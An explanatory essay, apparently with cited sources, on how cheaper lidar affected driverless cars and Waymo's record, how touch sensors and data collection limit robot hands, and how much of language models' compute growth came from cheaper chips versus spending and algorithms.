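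Epoch AI's price-performance figure for AI chips implies that a given amount of computing gets 33% cheaper each year.

The lidars in the table are very different devices, however. The HDL-64E scanned in all directions, and a carmaker would need three ATX units to do the same. At $600 for the set, the price fell 24% a year. Hesai (2025) expects a car that drives itself in limited conditions, with a person ready to take over, to need three to six lidars costing roughly $500 to $1,000 in total. Those totals imply a fall of 21% to 24% a year.

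The $7,999 unit also had only a quarter as many beams as the $75,000 one, so the price per beam fell less steeply, from about $1,170 to $500. Only the VLP-16 appears twice in the table, and its price halved in 40 months, a decline of about 19% a year. Velodyne made that cut in one step, and Vision Systems Design's *Velodyne drops LIDAR cost with eye toward autonomous vehicle deployment* (2018) quotes Hall crediting higher demand and production.

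Hesai's sales figures support the $200 price, which could otherwise be a special offer for a few large customers. The company's average price per lidar fell from about $530 in 2024 to $260 in 2025, mainly because cheaper models for ordinary cars made up more of its sales. In the third quarter of 2026, Hesai's lidar business took in 978 million yuan and shipped about 729,700 units, according to 刘 (2026), in *第三季度营收同比增长34.3%，激光雷达出货量同比增长超六成 禾赛科技CFO樊鹏*. That averages 1,340 yuan per unit, or almost exactly $200, including more expensive sensors for robotaxis.

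### Why lidar became cheaper

Traditional lidars contained hundreds of separate parts, which workers assembled and aligned by hand. Hesai moved most of the electronics onto a few custom chips. Its annual report compares two of its spinning sensors, the Pandar128 from 2020 and the OT128 from 2024, which have the same range, resolution and all-round view. The newer one has 66% fewer components, and its key production steps take nearly 95% less time. Hesai also reports that the transmitter and receiver for one laser channel cost less than a twentieth as much in 2023 as in 2016, a fall of at least 35% a year. The cost per channel is a better measure of technical progress than the prices of different models, although the figure comes from the manufacturer.

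Many newer lidars use lasers that shine upward from the surface of a chip, so a factory can make a whole array of them together. These lasers used to be too weak for long distances, but Hesai developed a more powerful version. The ATX sweeps the light from side to side with a rotating mirror instead of spinning the lasers, and electronics switch between lasers aimed at different heights.

Some makers have replaced the detectors with grids of light-sensitive cells that closely resemble the pixels of a CMOS camera chip, according to *LiDAR (Automotive, Pan-Robotics, etc.) Application Research Report, 2025-2026*. Adding channels to such a lidar is much like adding pixels to a camera, so lidar has benefited from some of the same manufacturing advances that made cameras and processors cheap.

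Nikkei Asia's *China LiDAR maker Hesai looks to prove Musk wrong* reports that Hesai began developing a $500 lidar with outside partners in 2022 and struggled to reduce the price further. It then started making its own lasers, receivers and laser-driver circuits. Chief executive Li Yifan says this also gave the designers quick feedback from the factory.

None of this would have brought the price down so far without very large orders. Velodyne planned to make a million units a year by 2018, but no company made that many in a year until Hesai did in September 2025. Most of the demand came from China. Yole Group, a market research firm cited by All About Industries, found that carmakers and robotaxi companies installed more than 1.6 million lidars in 2024, and that Chinese carmakers accounted for 92% of them. In December 2025, 18.5% of new passenger cars in China had lidar.

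These were mostly ordinary cars with driver assistance, in which a person remains responsible for the driving. Western carmakers generally use only cameras and radar for such systems. Chinese car buyers therefore paid for much of lidar's development, as video game players had for the GPU's. Low prices and high sales also reinforced each other, so it is hard to say how much of the fall in price each cause explains. Selling at a loss is unlikely to explain it, since Hesai had a 41% gross margin in the third quarter of 2026.

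### Reliability

A car's sensor has to survive years of vibration, heat, damp and road salt. Hesai puts its lidars through more than 60 reliability tests and says its chips, which need less manual alignment, have significantly reduced defects, but its standard warranty generally lasts up to one year. Some cheaper designs use fewer lasers and steer them with two moving mirrors. China Insights Consultancy warns that these designs must move a mirror faster to cover the same scene, which shortens the sensor's life.

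Even a lidar that is working perfectly can also miss dark surfaces, because they return little light. The ATX has a maximum range of 300 meters, but 230 meters for a surface that reflects 10% of the light. Black tires on the road are especially hard to see. Huawei's 896-channel lidar, introduced in March 2026, can recognize one at 122 meters, compared with 42 meters before. At 65 miles an hour, that gives 4.2 seconds of warning instead of 1.4. Rain, fog and exhaust create false reflections, and so can pulses from other cars' lidars. Hesai gives its pulses a code to distinguish them from those of other lidars, and says its software filters out more than 99.9% of the noise from weather and dust.

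Hesai's head of sales, Bob in den Bosch, expects the market to split between sensors at $200 or less for driver assistance and sensors at $500 or more for cars that take over the driving. The $200 figure is therefore a poor estimate of what a robotaxi's main sensor costs.

### Waymo's mixed sensors and Tesla's cameras

Waymo, which began as Google's driverless-car project in 2009, combines several kinds of sensor. Its fifth-generation system has five lidars, six radars and 29 cameras, according to International Business Times UK's *Waymo Makes Big Announcement as the EV Giant's Driverless Taxis Begin Driving* (2025). Tesla relies on cameras. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that advanced cameras are enough, and in 2019 he said that anyone relying on lidar was "doomed", citing its cost. Falling prices have weakened that argument, but cost still matters somewhat to a company selling cars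 in large numbers, because sensors that add $1,000 per car add a billion dollars for every million cars.

In August 2025 Musk made a different argument, that lidar and radar can disagree with cameras and that this "sensor contention" makes driving more dangerous. Suppose, for example, that a camera and a lidar each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent. If the car brakes when either detects something, it misses one obstacle in a million, but it also brakes for the false alarms of both, about twice as many as with one sensor. If it brakes only when both agree, false alarms become rare, but it misses about one obstacle in 500, twice as many as with one sensor.

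Musk is right that adding a sensor does not automatically make a car safer. But software can weigh the sensors differently in each situation, such as by trusting lidar more at night, so the example supports writing careful software more than removing the lidar. The benefit is smaller than the one-in-a-million figure suggests, because thick fog can affect both sensors at once.

Other companies' choices are inconclusive. Nikkei Asia reports that the carmaker Xpeng and the internet company Baidu have moved away from lidar, but Hesai's annual report lists new lidar orders for Baidu's robotaxis.

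### What the crash data can and cannot settle

Waymo has published an analysis of 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver through June 2026. It compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
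| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The gap is too large to be due to chance, though its size depends on some assumptions. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes because people do not report an estimated 32% of them to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage would be 74%. The results also vary by city, from 65% fewer injury crashes in Los Angeles to 90% fewer in San Francisco. Waymo's advantage was largest in crashes involving no other vehicle, with 2 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 72, and nearly as large at intersections, with 15 compared with 404. It was much smaller in front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with 169. The human figures exclude freeways, and none of the cities has much snow.

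An outside study reached a similar conclusion. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the US insurance industry's road-safety institute (IIHS), counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles.

None of these figures compares lidar with cameras. A fair test would need crash rates for Teslas with nobody ready to take over, on streets similar to Waymo's and with the same definition of a crash. Data from supervised Teslas would not be enough, because a person may prevent crashes the software would have caused. Even a fair comparison would not isolate the effect of lidar, because Waymo's software and maps also differ from Tesla's. A better experiment would run the same car's software with and without lidar. Li Auto, a Hesai customer, reports that cars with lidar can avoid 90% of fatal highway accidents, but this is weak evidence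 because it is a customer's claim and lacks a matched group of cars without lidar.

More precise sensors may not solve some of the problems Waymo's cars have had on freeways. Musk said conflicting sensors were the reason the cars could not drive on highways. Three months later, on November 12, 2025, Waymo opened freeway rides to some customers. It paused them in May 2026 and in June recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles because the software had failed to recognize ramp closures and construction zones. The recall report described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed work zones, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that the cars returned to freeways in July.

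On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in all five regions where it offered them. Waymo said the Route 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

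The cars may have detected objects correctly but failed to understand what they meant, which is a simpler explanation for these incidents than a sensor conflict, though a conflict could have contributed. A lidar can locate a traffic cone or a patrol car to within a few centimeters, but its measurements don't show that the lane is closed or that an officer wants everyone to slow down. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) reports that Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told a local television station that an automated vehicle can identify everything on the road but often "can't understand context". An earlier recall of about 3,000 cars over passing school buses with their stop signs out fits this explanation.

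### Did cheaper lidar speed up driverless driving?

The dates suggest that falling lidar prices were not the main cause of Waymo's progress. Google started its self-driving project in 2009, when lidar was still very expensive. By November 2017 Waymo was running cars on public roads near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat, two months before the 16-beam unit fell to $4,000. The service grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Hesai began mass-producing the $200 ATX only in January 2025, so it can hardly explain that growth.

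The fall in lidar prices from $75,000 to $4,000 makes a great difference to a taxi business, but the later fall to $200 matters little. If a lidar lasts for 200,000 miles, a $75,000 unit adds roughly 38 cents to the cost of each mile, a $4,000 unit adds 2 cents, and a $200 unit adds a tenth of a cent. According to Hesai's annual report, robotaxi companies are also less sensitive to price than carmakers because they care more about performance and quality.

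Cheaper units probably helped more companies enter the field. Fitting 100 test cars with one HDL-64E each would have cost $7.5 million, which Google could easily afford but a university or small startup could not. Using the 16-beam unit at its 2018 price would have reduced the cost to $400,000, though with a less detailed view. GPUs had a similar effect for small research groups in 2012.

Testing takes time even when sensors are cheap. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have a serious-injury crash about once every 4.8 million miles. A company's cars would have to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash for it to be 95% confident that they were better than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take almost three years to cover that distance. Every serious crash would lengthen the test, and a major software change could make some of the earlier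 miles less relevant. Cheaper lidar allows a larger fleet, but the cars and the people who supervise them still cost money.

Waymo's cars also need maps, and Quartz (2026) notes that they drive only on roads the company has already mapped. Nokia and Microsoft used the HDL-64E lidar to map streets. But a company has to map each new city, and roadworks can make a map wrong overnight.

Regulators also control the pace of Waymo's expansion. The company needs permission from two California agencies to carry passengers, and the Department of Motor Vehicles will keep the freeway ban until Waymo shows that its cars can respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo began aiming for freeways in 2009 and took 16 years to offer rides on them. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes the company's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, calling freeway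 driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master."

China's passenger cars are the clearest evidence that cheap lidar is not enough to let a car drive unsupervised. A $4,000 sensor would be a fifth of the price of a $20,000 car, while a $200 sensor is 1%, so the fall in price put lidar within reach of ordinary buyers. By the end of 2025 carmakers had installed more than five million lidars in Chinese passenger cars. Most of those cars can steer and brake by themselves for long stretches, but their drivers still have to watch the road.

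## Touch, cameras and data collection for robot hands

Unlike a driverless car, which has to avoid contact, a robot hand has to touch things in the right place and with the right force. Robot hands can use the same kinds of network and chip as other AI systems, but there was no large supply of data on force, contact and movement to train them. A shortage of data about the physical world may therefore limit robot hands more than chips do.

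### Why robot data are scarce

People had filled the web with text before anyone trained a large language model on it. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, and that Epoch AI estimates roughly 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text exist. Text also contains the answers needed for training, because a developer can hide the next word and have the model predict it.

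A robot that learns by imitation needs recordings that include a robot's movements, because its model learns to predict the next movement from the camera pictures and joint positions at a given moment. Web videos of people at work don't record robot movements or force. The largest open collection of recordings of robots performing tasks has only 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*.

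In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) measures the shortage of robot data in time. Someone reading 240 words a minute without stopping would read about 12.6 trillion words in 100,000 years, roughly the size of a large model's training text. The open robot collection holds 146 days of data. The comparison is loose because an hour of reading and an hour of folding shirts do not teach the same amount.

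Simulation could turn computing power into robot data. It works well for walking. The startup Skild, for example, trained a four-legged robot for the equivalent of 1,000 years in a simulator. Contact between a hand and an object is harder to simulate. In a 2017 experiment that Understanding AI describes, a virtual robot took 50 hours to learn to hammer a nail by itself, but about six when researchers gave it 25 human demonstrations. Without the demonstrations, it learned an awkward grip that probably would not work in reality, partly because the simulator modeled friction poorly. The Allen Institute for AI later generated 5,704 hours of simulated manipulation, enough for a real robot to put an apple on a plate, but the data left out cloth, food and tight insertions.

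### From depth cameras to touch

Microsoft released the Kinect in November 2010 as a $150 motion controller for its Xbox 360 game console. It projected a pattern of infrared dots and calculated distance from how the pattern shifted, producing 30 depth images a second. Robotics laboratories had been paying thousands of dollars for comparable sensors. Within days, hobbyists had written free software to connect the Kinect to an ordinary computer, and researchers soon used the sensor to map rooms and find objects for robots to pick up. But a depth camera cannot capture what is behind the robot's fingers, and it does not measure force.

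Yuan, Dong and Adelson (2017), in *GelSight*, describe a touch sensor built around an ordinary camera. It works in four steps:

1. An object presses into a slab of soft, clear gel with a reflective coating, and the coating takes on the object's shape.
2. Red, green and blue lights shine on the coating from different directions, and a camera behind the gel photographs it. The color of each spot depends on which way the surface tilts there.
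3. Software converts each color into a slope, using a table that the makers prepared by pressing a ball of known size into the gel.
4. The software adds up the slopes to get a height map. If neighboring points are 0.05 millimeters apart and the slopes between them are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, the surface rises by 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.04 millimeters.

The height map shows the object's shape and where it touches the gel. Black dots printed under the coating move sideways when the object pulls on the gel, which helps detect slipping. Versions for robot fingers resolve details of 0.03 to 0.1 millimeters and can usually detect forces below 0.05 newtons, the weight of about five grams.

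DIGIT, which Lambeta, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *DIGIT*, designed at Facebook, made the idea small and cheap. It weighs 20 grams, fits on a robot fingertip and uses a mass-produced CMOS camera chip. The designers estimated a manufacturing cost of $15 each in batches of 1,000. Buyers can pay far more for a finished product, as prices in Zorin, Si and colleagues (2026), in *TacO*, show:

| Sensor | What it measures | Detail | Price |
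|---|---|---|---|
| Daimon | Shape of a soft surface, by camera | 320 × 240 pixels | $965 |
| FlexiTac | Pressure | 12 × 32 points, 2 mm each | $35 |
| Contact microphone | Vibration | One signal, 44,100 readings a second | $27 |
| Force-sensing resistor | Pressure | One number | $5 |

More detailed sensor data did not always improve results. When Zorin and colleagues had a robot move cans of unknown weight, success with heavy cans rose from six in ten to ten in ten with the microphone but fell slightly with the Daimon sensor. Each figure comes from only ten trials, so the differences are uncertain.

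Many robots instead have a force sensor in the wrist, which measures the total force in three directions and the twist around three axes, as EE World's *How is the sense of touch being integrated into humanoid robots?* explains. Suppose two fingers squeeze an egg with 5 newtons each. The two forces cancel at the wrist, so the sensor measures only the egg's weight, about 0.6 newtons, and can't detect that the shell is about to crack. A robot can also estimate force from the effort of its joint motors, but friction in the gears hides small changes. Wrist and joint sensors last longer because they don't rub against objects.

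Wear is a serious problem for fingertip sensors. In an abrasion test, 15 passes destroyed two older gels but barely affected DIGIT's gel. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) reports that in a test of the ORCA robot hand, the silicone skin on two fingertips degraded after about 2,000 to 4,000 grasps, long before the rest of the hand wore out. At one grasp every ten seconds, 4,000 grasps take about 11 hours.

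### Three ways to record demonstrations

In remote control, or teleoperation, a person steers a robot through a task while a computer records its camera images and joint movements. The recorded movements are certain to suit that robot. However, Potter notes that the operator often cannot feel the object and that only a fraction of the recordings are useful. A low-cost station costs about $20,000, according to *HumanScale* (2026).

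A person can also carry a hand-held gripper with a camera, which records roughly what a robot with the same gripper would see. This requires no robot, but *EgoLive* (2026) notes that these devices usually suit only particular robots. The cheapest method is to put a camera on someone's head while they work.

| Method | Equipment | Reported volume | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Robot and control station | 3,500 hours in the largest open collection | Slow, and needs a robot |
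| Hand-held gripper | Gripper with camera | 270,000 hours at the startup Generalist AI | Suits particular grippers |
| First-person video | Head-mounted camera | 160,000 hours a month at the data company Micro1 | No record of force, and hands differ from grippers |

The figure for the hand-held method comes from Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. Yang (2026) reports in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* that Micro1's videos come from about 4,000 people in 71 countries. Giving each person a $20,000 robot station would cost $80 million.

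Wages for first-person video can be very low. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026) describes a Chinese clothing factory that pays workers an extra 10 yuan an hour, about $1.50, to wear cameras at their sewing machines. Data collected without robots sells for 100 to 300 yuan an hour. But an industry expert quoted in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) estimates that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to capture and another 500 to 700 yuan to prepare for training, so the lower prices are probably for footage that has had much less processing. Another supplier told Yang that only about half the submitted video was usable.

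*SuperSuit* (2026) compares two ways of collecting robot training data: remote control and a suit that records the wearer's movements. For a crate-stacking task, collecting 400 demonstrations in the suit and 10 by remote control took about 13 hours, while collecting 410 by remote control took 31. The robot succeeded in 13 of 20 trials when trained on the mixed data and 15 of 20 when trained on remote-control data alone. But it still succeeded in 12 trials when trained on only 210 remote-control demonstrations, which took about 16 hours to collect, so the suit saved little labor for a similar result. The suit's larger advantage was that data collection required the robot for less than an hour.

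### The same robot with and without touch

Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, trained one robot arm on the same demonstrations with and without readings from two FlexiTac pads on its gripper. The robot always had cameras that viewed the whole scene. On three tasks, the researchers also tested it with and without a camera on the wrist. The table gives successes in 60 trials:

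| Task | Scene cameras only | With touch | With wrist camera | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a marker out of an opaque bag | 13 | 49 | 30 | 43 |
| Insert a plug | 9 | 28 | 20 | 30 |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 13 | 43 | 28 | 39 |

Touch more than tripled success in the bag, where the cameras could not see the marker. It made no difference when the robot placed a rigid block in plain view, with 15 successes in 25 either way. Two pads at $35 each helped more than a wrist camera on all three tasks in the table, although the difference for the plug could be due to chance. The researchers trained each version only once, so training them again might give different results.

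Human labor constrained this experiment more than computing did. People had to record 1,396 demonstrations and then supervise 1,000 robot trials. The network has about 57 million weights, slightly fewer than AlexNet. By a rough count, each training run took 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, also close to AlexNet's total. An H100 running at a third of its 16-bit speed could finish a run in about 20 minutes.

Adding touch sensors does not always improve performance. *ContactBench 1.0* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two camera-only methods with related methods that also used GelSight touch sensors. The best camera-only model tightened a screw with an Allen key in 17 of 30 trials, while the related model with touch succeeded in 3. The same two models plugged in a charger 6 and 4 times, respectively. The methods also differed in design and earlier training, so this is a less direct test of touch than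 the Toyota Research Institute experiment by Yang and colleagues. Xiang and colleagues suspect that the sensors covered too little of the gripper and that the models had trouble turning touch readings into suitable movements. The models with touch did adapt better to changes that were hard to see, such as a stiffer mechanism.

*TacInno* (2026) gives some support to the second explanation. The study replaced the touch readings of several trained models with a fixed "no contact" signal. One model's success at lifting a can fell only from 94% to 80%, and its success at lifting a bottle rose from 61% to 77%, so it was making little use of touch. *TacInno*'s own model clearly depended on touch, because its success with the can fell from 88% to zero. But even with its sensors working, it lifted the can less often than the first model did.

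### How success grows with more data

*EgoScale* (2026) trained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of first-person video, trained each one further for the robot, and scored how much of several real tasks it completed. Models trained on more video scored higher. The error in predicting human movements fell by about the same amount each time the video doubled, so another improvement as large as the one from 1,000 to 20,000 hours would require a total of 400,000 hours.

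易 reports that Nvidia's GR00T 2 model learned from more than 400,000 hours of human video, and that average progress on 72 tasks rose from 50% to 70%. This measure includes partly finished tasks, so the rate of complete success may be lower. EconoTimes points out that *EgoScale* also needed matched human and robot demonstrations, so the video did not replace robot data altogether.

High reliability may require far more data for each task. *SuperSuit*'s robot failed to stack the crates in 16 of 20 trials after training on 60 remote-control demonstrations, and in 5 of 20 after training on 410. Each doubling of the data cut failures by roughly a third. If that trend continued, 99% success would take about 80,000 demonstrations, or some 6,000 hours of remote control for one task. The estimate is rough because each failure rate comes from only 20 trials.

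*The Curse of Precision* (2026) found similar declines in failure on three tasks, and a much steeper cost for precision:

log N = a + b / (P − c)

Here N is the number of demonstrations needed, P is the error the task allows, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the results. If c is zero and a task needs 100 demonstrations when the allowed error is 2 millimeters and 1,000 when it is 1 millimeter, the formula gives 100,000 at half a millimeter. If this relationship holds widely, collecting more of the same data is a poor way to learn very precise work.

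Training one model on many tasks may avoid much of this data collection. The Robot Report says Generalist AI's GEN-1 model averages 99% success on tasks where earlier models reached 64%, with only one hour of robot data for each result. These are the company's own figures for tasks it selected, but they suggest that the 6,000-hour estimate need not apply separately to every new task.

### Better sensors or more video?

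In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, argues that human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch, which companies do not capture when they film people's hands. He expects humanoid robots trained on such video to remain clumsy despite the billions of dollars spent on them.

Companies that collect data at scale are more optimistic about cameras. Generalist AI said that robotics was "no longer limited by data" once it had its 270,000 hours, whereas a vice president at Micro1 told Yang that robots probably need billions of hours. Both companies have a commercial interest in these claims. At its current rate, Micro1 would take 520 years to collect one billion hours.

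Experiments suggest that how much touch helps a robot hand depends on the task. *RealDexUMI* (2026) reports that removing touch cut average success across eight tasks from 88.75% to 70%, so cameras were enough for most of the robot's successes. The losses came mainly on tasks such as inserting plugs and picking tea. For one tight insertion, *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision–Tactile–Language–Action Models* (2026) reports 99% success with touch and 31% without. That system was built around a general AI model, so progress in language models may also help robots make better use of their sensors.

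Touch sensing can also make additional demonstrations more useful. *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) held the number of robot demonstrations at 150 per task and added human demonstrations that included touch. Average success on three tasks rose from zero with no human demonstrations to 29% with 500 and 84% with 1,000. On a wider set of five tasks, the full system succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 26% for a version without touch.

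Robots might benefit from touch data without having touch sensors on every finger. *FELT* (2026) trained a model to predict touch readings from camera pictures. On all four tasks, robots using the predictions did better than robots using the pictures alone. Some of the useful information was evidently already in the pictures, but training the predictor still required real touch sensors. Touch sensors would therefore be valuable for collecting training data even if most working robots had only cameras.

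Few researchers have tested Brooks's view directly, because few use touch at all. Abuelsamen reviewed 113 studies of learned control for robot hands and found only eight in which the finished system used a real touch sensor on the hand. Most of the eight used simple sensors, some of which detected only whether contact had occurred. Abuelsamen argues that price is no longer the obstacle, since DIGIT's parts cost so little. Poor durability and the lack of suitable training data seem more likely explanations.

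Goldberg favors using conventional engineering to make robots useful at narrow jobs first, then collecting data while they work. Goldberg reports that Ambi Robotics has gathered 200,000 hours of data from machines that have sorted 100 million packages. Such data cost little extra to record, but they don't help much in teaching robots to fasten buttons or tie shoelaces.

### Unfamiliar homes and objects

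Robots still do much worse in homes than in places arranged for them. According to Mediafax's *O nouă meserie în era AI*, humanoid robots complete nearly 100% of their tasks in factories and warehouses, but only 70% to 80% of simple household jobs such as folding a T-shirt. At a 75% success rate, a robot would fold ten shirts in a row without a mistake about 6% of the time.

Robots can struggle even with familiar tasks. Xiang and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations of each task and tested robots on the same tasks. Apart from opening a door with a knob, the best success rate was 57%. A robot in a home would also encounter locks, plugs and utensils with shapes that were not in its demonstrations.

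High success rates from individual laboratories are hard to compare with these figures. Abuelsamen found that 98 of the 113 studies defined success, but no two defined it the same way, and only 70 stated how many trials they ran. The number of trials matters because a robot that succeeds in all 20 of its trials could still have a true failure rate of about one in seven.

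## How much of language models' progress came from hardware

Language-model developers could train on text from the web, so they avoided the data shortage that holds back robot hands. They could improve their models by buying more chips, and they bought many. The training compute of the leading models grew about 10,000-fold between 2020 and 2026. By the usual calculation, cheaper chips account for about an eighth of the yearly growth in effective compute, extra spending for a little over a third and better algorithms for about half. This calculation does not show how fast the models would have improved if chips had stayed expensive.

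### How Epoch AI measures the growth of compute

According to Epoch AI, the training compute of the top five language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Developers rarely publish the number of operations in a training run, so outsiders usually have to estimate it, as OpenAI did for AlexNet.

The largest known AI data center in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At full theoretical speed it could train GPT-3 in three and a half minutes, compared with about ten years for a single H100.

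A separate series adds up the computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter. That total grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for chips, and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The series counts chips when they are sold, which may be well before anyone switches them on.

For price-performance, Epoch AI uses sales and price data for 24 chips. It rates each chip by its peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value, then divides the total performance sold in a quarter by the total that buyers paid:

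performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

Chips that sell more therefore count for more. After inflation, the result rose 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI also publishes the figures for individual chips, which give these totals. One unit of computing here is the amount that $1 billion of H100s would supply at their 2025 price.

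| Quarter | Spending (billions of 2025 dollars) | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | Computing bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 3.8 | 0.92 | 3.5 |
| Q1 2024 | 22.4 | 0.94 | 21.2 |
| Q1 2025 | 42.0 | 1.60 | 67.3 |
| Q4 2025 | 60.1 | 2.32 | 139.8 |

Performance per dollar barely moved until the middle of 2024. It then grew by roughly 100% a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. Discounts on older chips contributed little, since Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and still cost $26,000 in 2025. The uneven growth also affects the headline figure. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives 40% a year, while fitting a line through all twelve quarters gives 49%, because the steep climb in the middle makes the line steeper.

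Growth factors multiply, so the usual way to divide credit between them is by logarithms. If one factor doubles and another quadruples, the total grows eightfold, or three doublings, so the first gets one third of the credit and the second gets two thirds. Between the first and last quarters in the table, spending rose 16-fold and performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold. By this method, spending accounts for 75% of the growth in computing bought, and performance per dollar accounts for 25%. If the comparison starts in early 2024, the share for performance per dollar rises to 48%, because that leaves out the year when spending rose sharply and performance per dollar did not improve. Shares measured over two or three years depend heavily on when a new generation of chips arrived.

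### Dividing a year's growth in effective compute

The other component of effective compute is algorithmic efficiency. Measuring its growth requires a capability score that means the same thing for models released years apart.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) built such a scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, so comparing capability with either is not circular. On this scale the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The team estimates that algorithmic efficiency rose about sixfold a year, which is higher than earlier estimates.

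With that figure, effective compute grows 5 × 6 = 30-fold a year:

| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | 1.49 | 0.40 | 12% |
| More spending and longer runs | 3.36 | 1.21 | 36% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 6 | 1.79 | 53% |
| Total | 30 | 3.40 | 100% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The middle row is a remainder, calculated by dividing the fivefold growth in training compute by 1.49, so it includes anything else that helps developers do more operations, such as keeping the chips busier.

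The three rates cover different periods. Training compute is measured from 2020 and price-performance from 2023, while the efficiency estimate uses models from a different span of several years. If chips improved more slowly before 2023, the table overstates hardware's share for the whole period. Even without this mismatch, the hardware share ranges from 9% to 15% within the confidence range.

The estimate for algorithms is less certain still. In an earlier study, published in 2024, Ho and other colleagues found that algorithmic efficiency had doubled every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or grown 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, the share of algorithms falls to 39% and that of price-performance rises to 15%. Algorithmic efficiency also includes some gains that come from data, such as when a developer filters its training text better and so needs fewer operations.

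The table may understate hardware's share because Epoch AI's price-performance figure excludes gains from using shorter numbers, while training compute counts operations whatever their length. A developer who moves from 16-bit to 8-bit training may get twice as many operations from the same chip, but the table attributes that gain to spending. If every leading developer had made that move over three years, operations per dollar would have grown 1.88-fold a year, and the hardware share would be 19%.

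If we take the top of the price-performance range, count the move to 8 bits and use the lower estimate for algorithms, all of which favor hardware, price-performance accounts for 28% of the growth. These figures make it hard to conclude that cheaper chips supplied most of it. A better objection is that the three terms are not independent.

### Two changes that save more at larger scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated where language models' efficiency gains had come from in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with a small Transformer that had the usual modern components, replaced components one at a time, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same error.

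They tested the function each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs, the way the network keeps track of word order, the steps that keep intermediate values in a manageable range, the rule for adjusting the weights, and the schedule for shrinking those adjustments during training. Most of these changes saved less than a factor of two, and the schedules made almost no difference.

The savings also overlapped. The team's modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard design for text before Transformers, but multiplying the separately measured savings would have predicted 21.7 times less. Other research estimated further gains of 2-fold from mixture-of-experts designs, 3-fold from better datasets and about 1.6-fold from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying all of these gives a total gain of about 76-fold.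 The 2024 study by Ho and others had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, nearly 300 times as much.

The experiments so far had used small amounts of compute, so the team asked whether the savings grow with scale. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million weights, and fitted a curve to each type:

error above the minimum = a / C^b

C is the training compute, and a and b are constants for each type of network. The minimum is the error that no network can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. A larger b means extra compute reduces the error faster. If the LSTM has exponent b and the Transformer has a larger exponent B, the saving from switching grows as C^(1 − b/B), where C is the compute the LSTM would have used. With exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, for instance, the saving grows as C^0.2, so it rises tenfold when compute rises 100,000-fold.

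The Transformer and the LSTM had different measured scaling exponents. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a loose error target and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. Extrapolating the curves to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a saving of about 77 times. A Transformer without its newer components had almost the same exponent as the modern one, which suggests that those components save about the same proportion of compute at any size.

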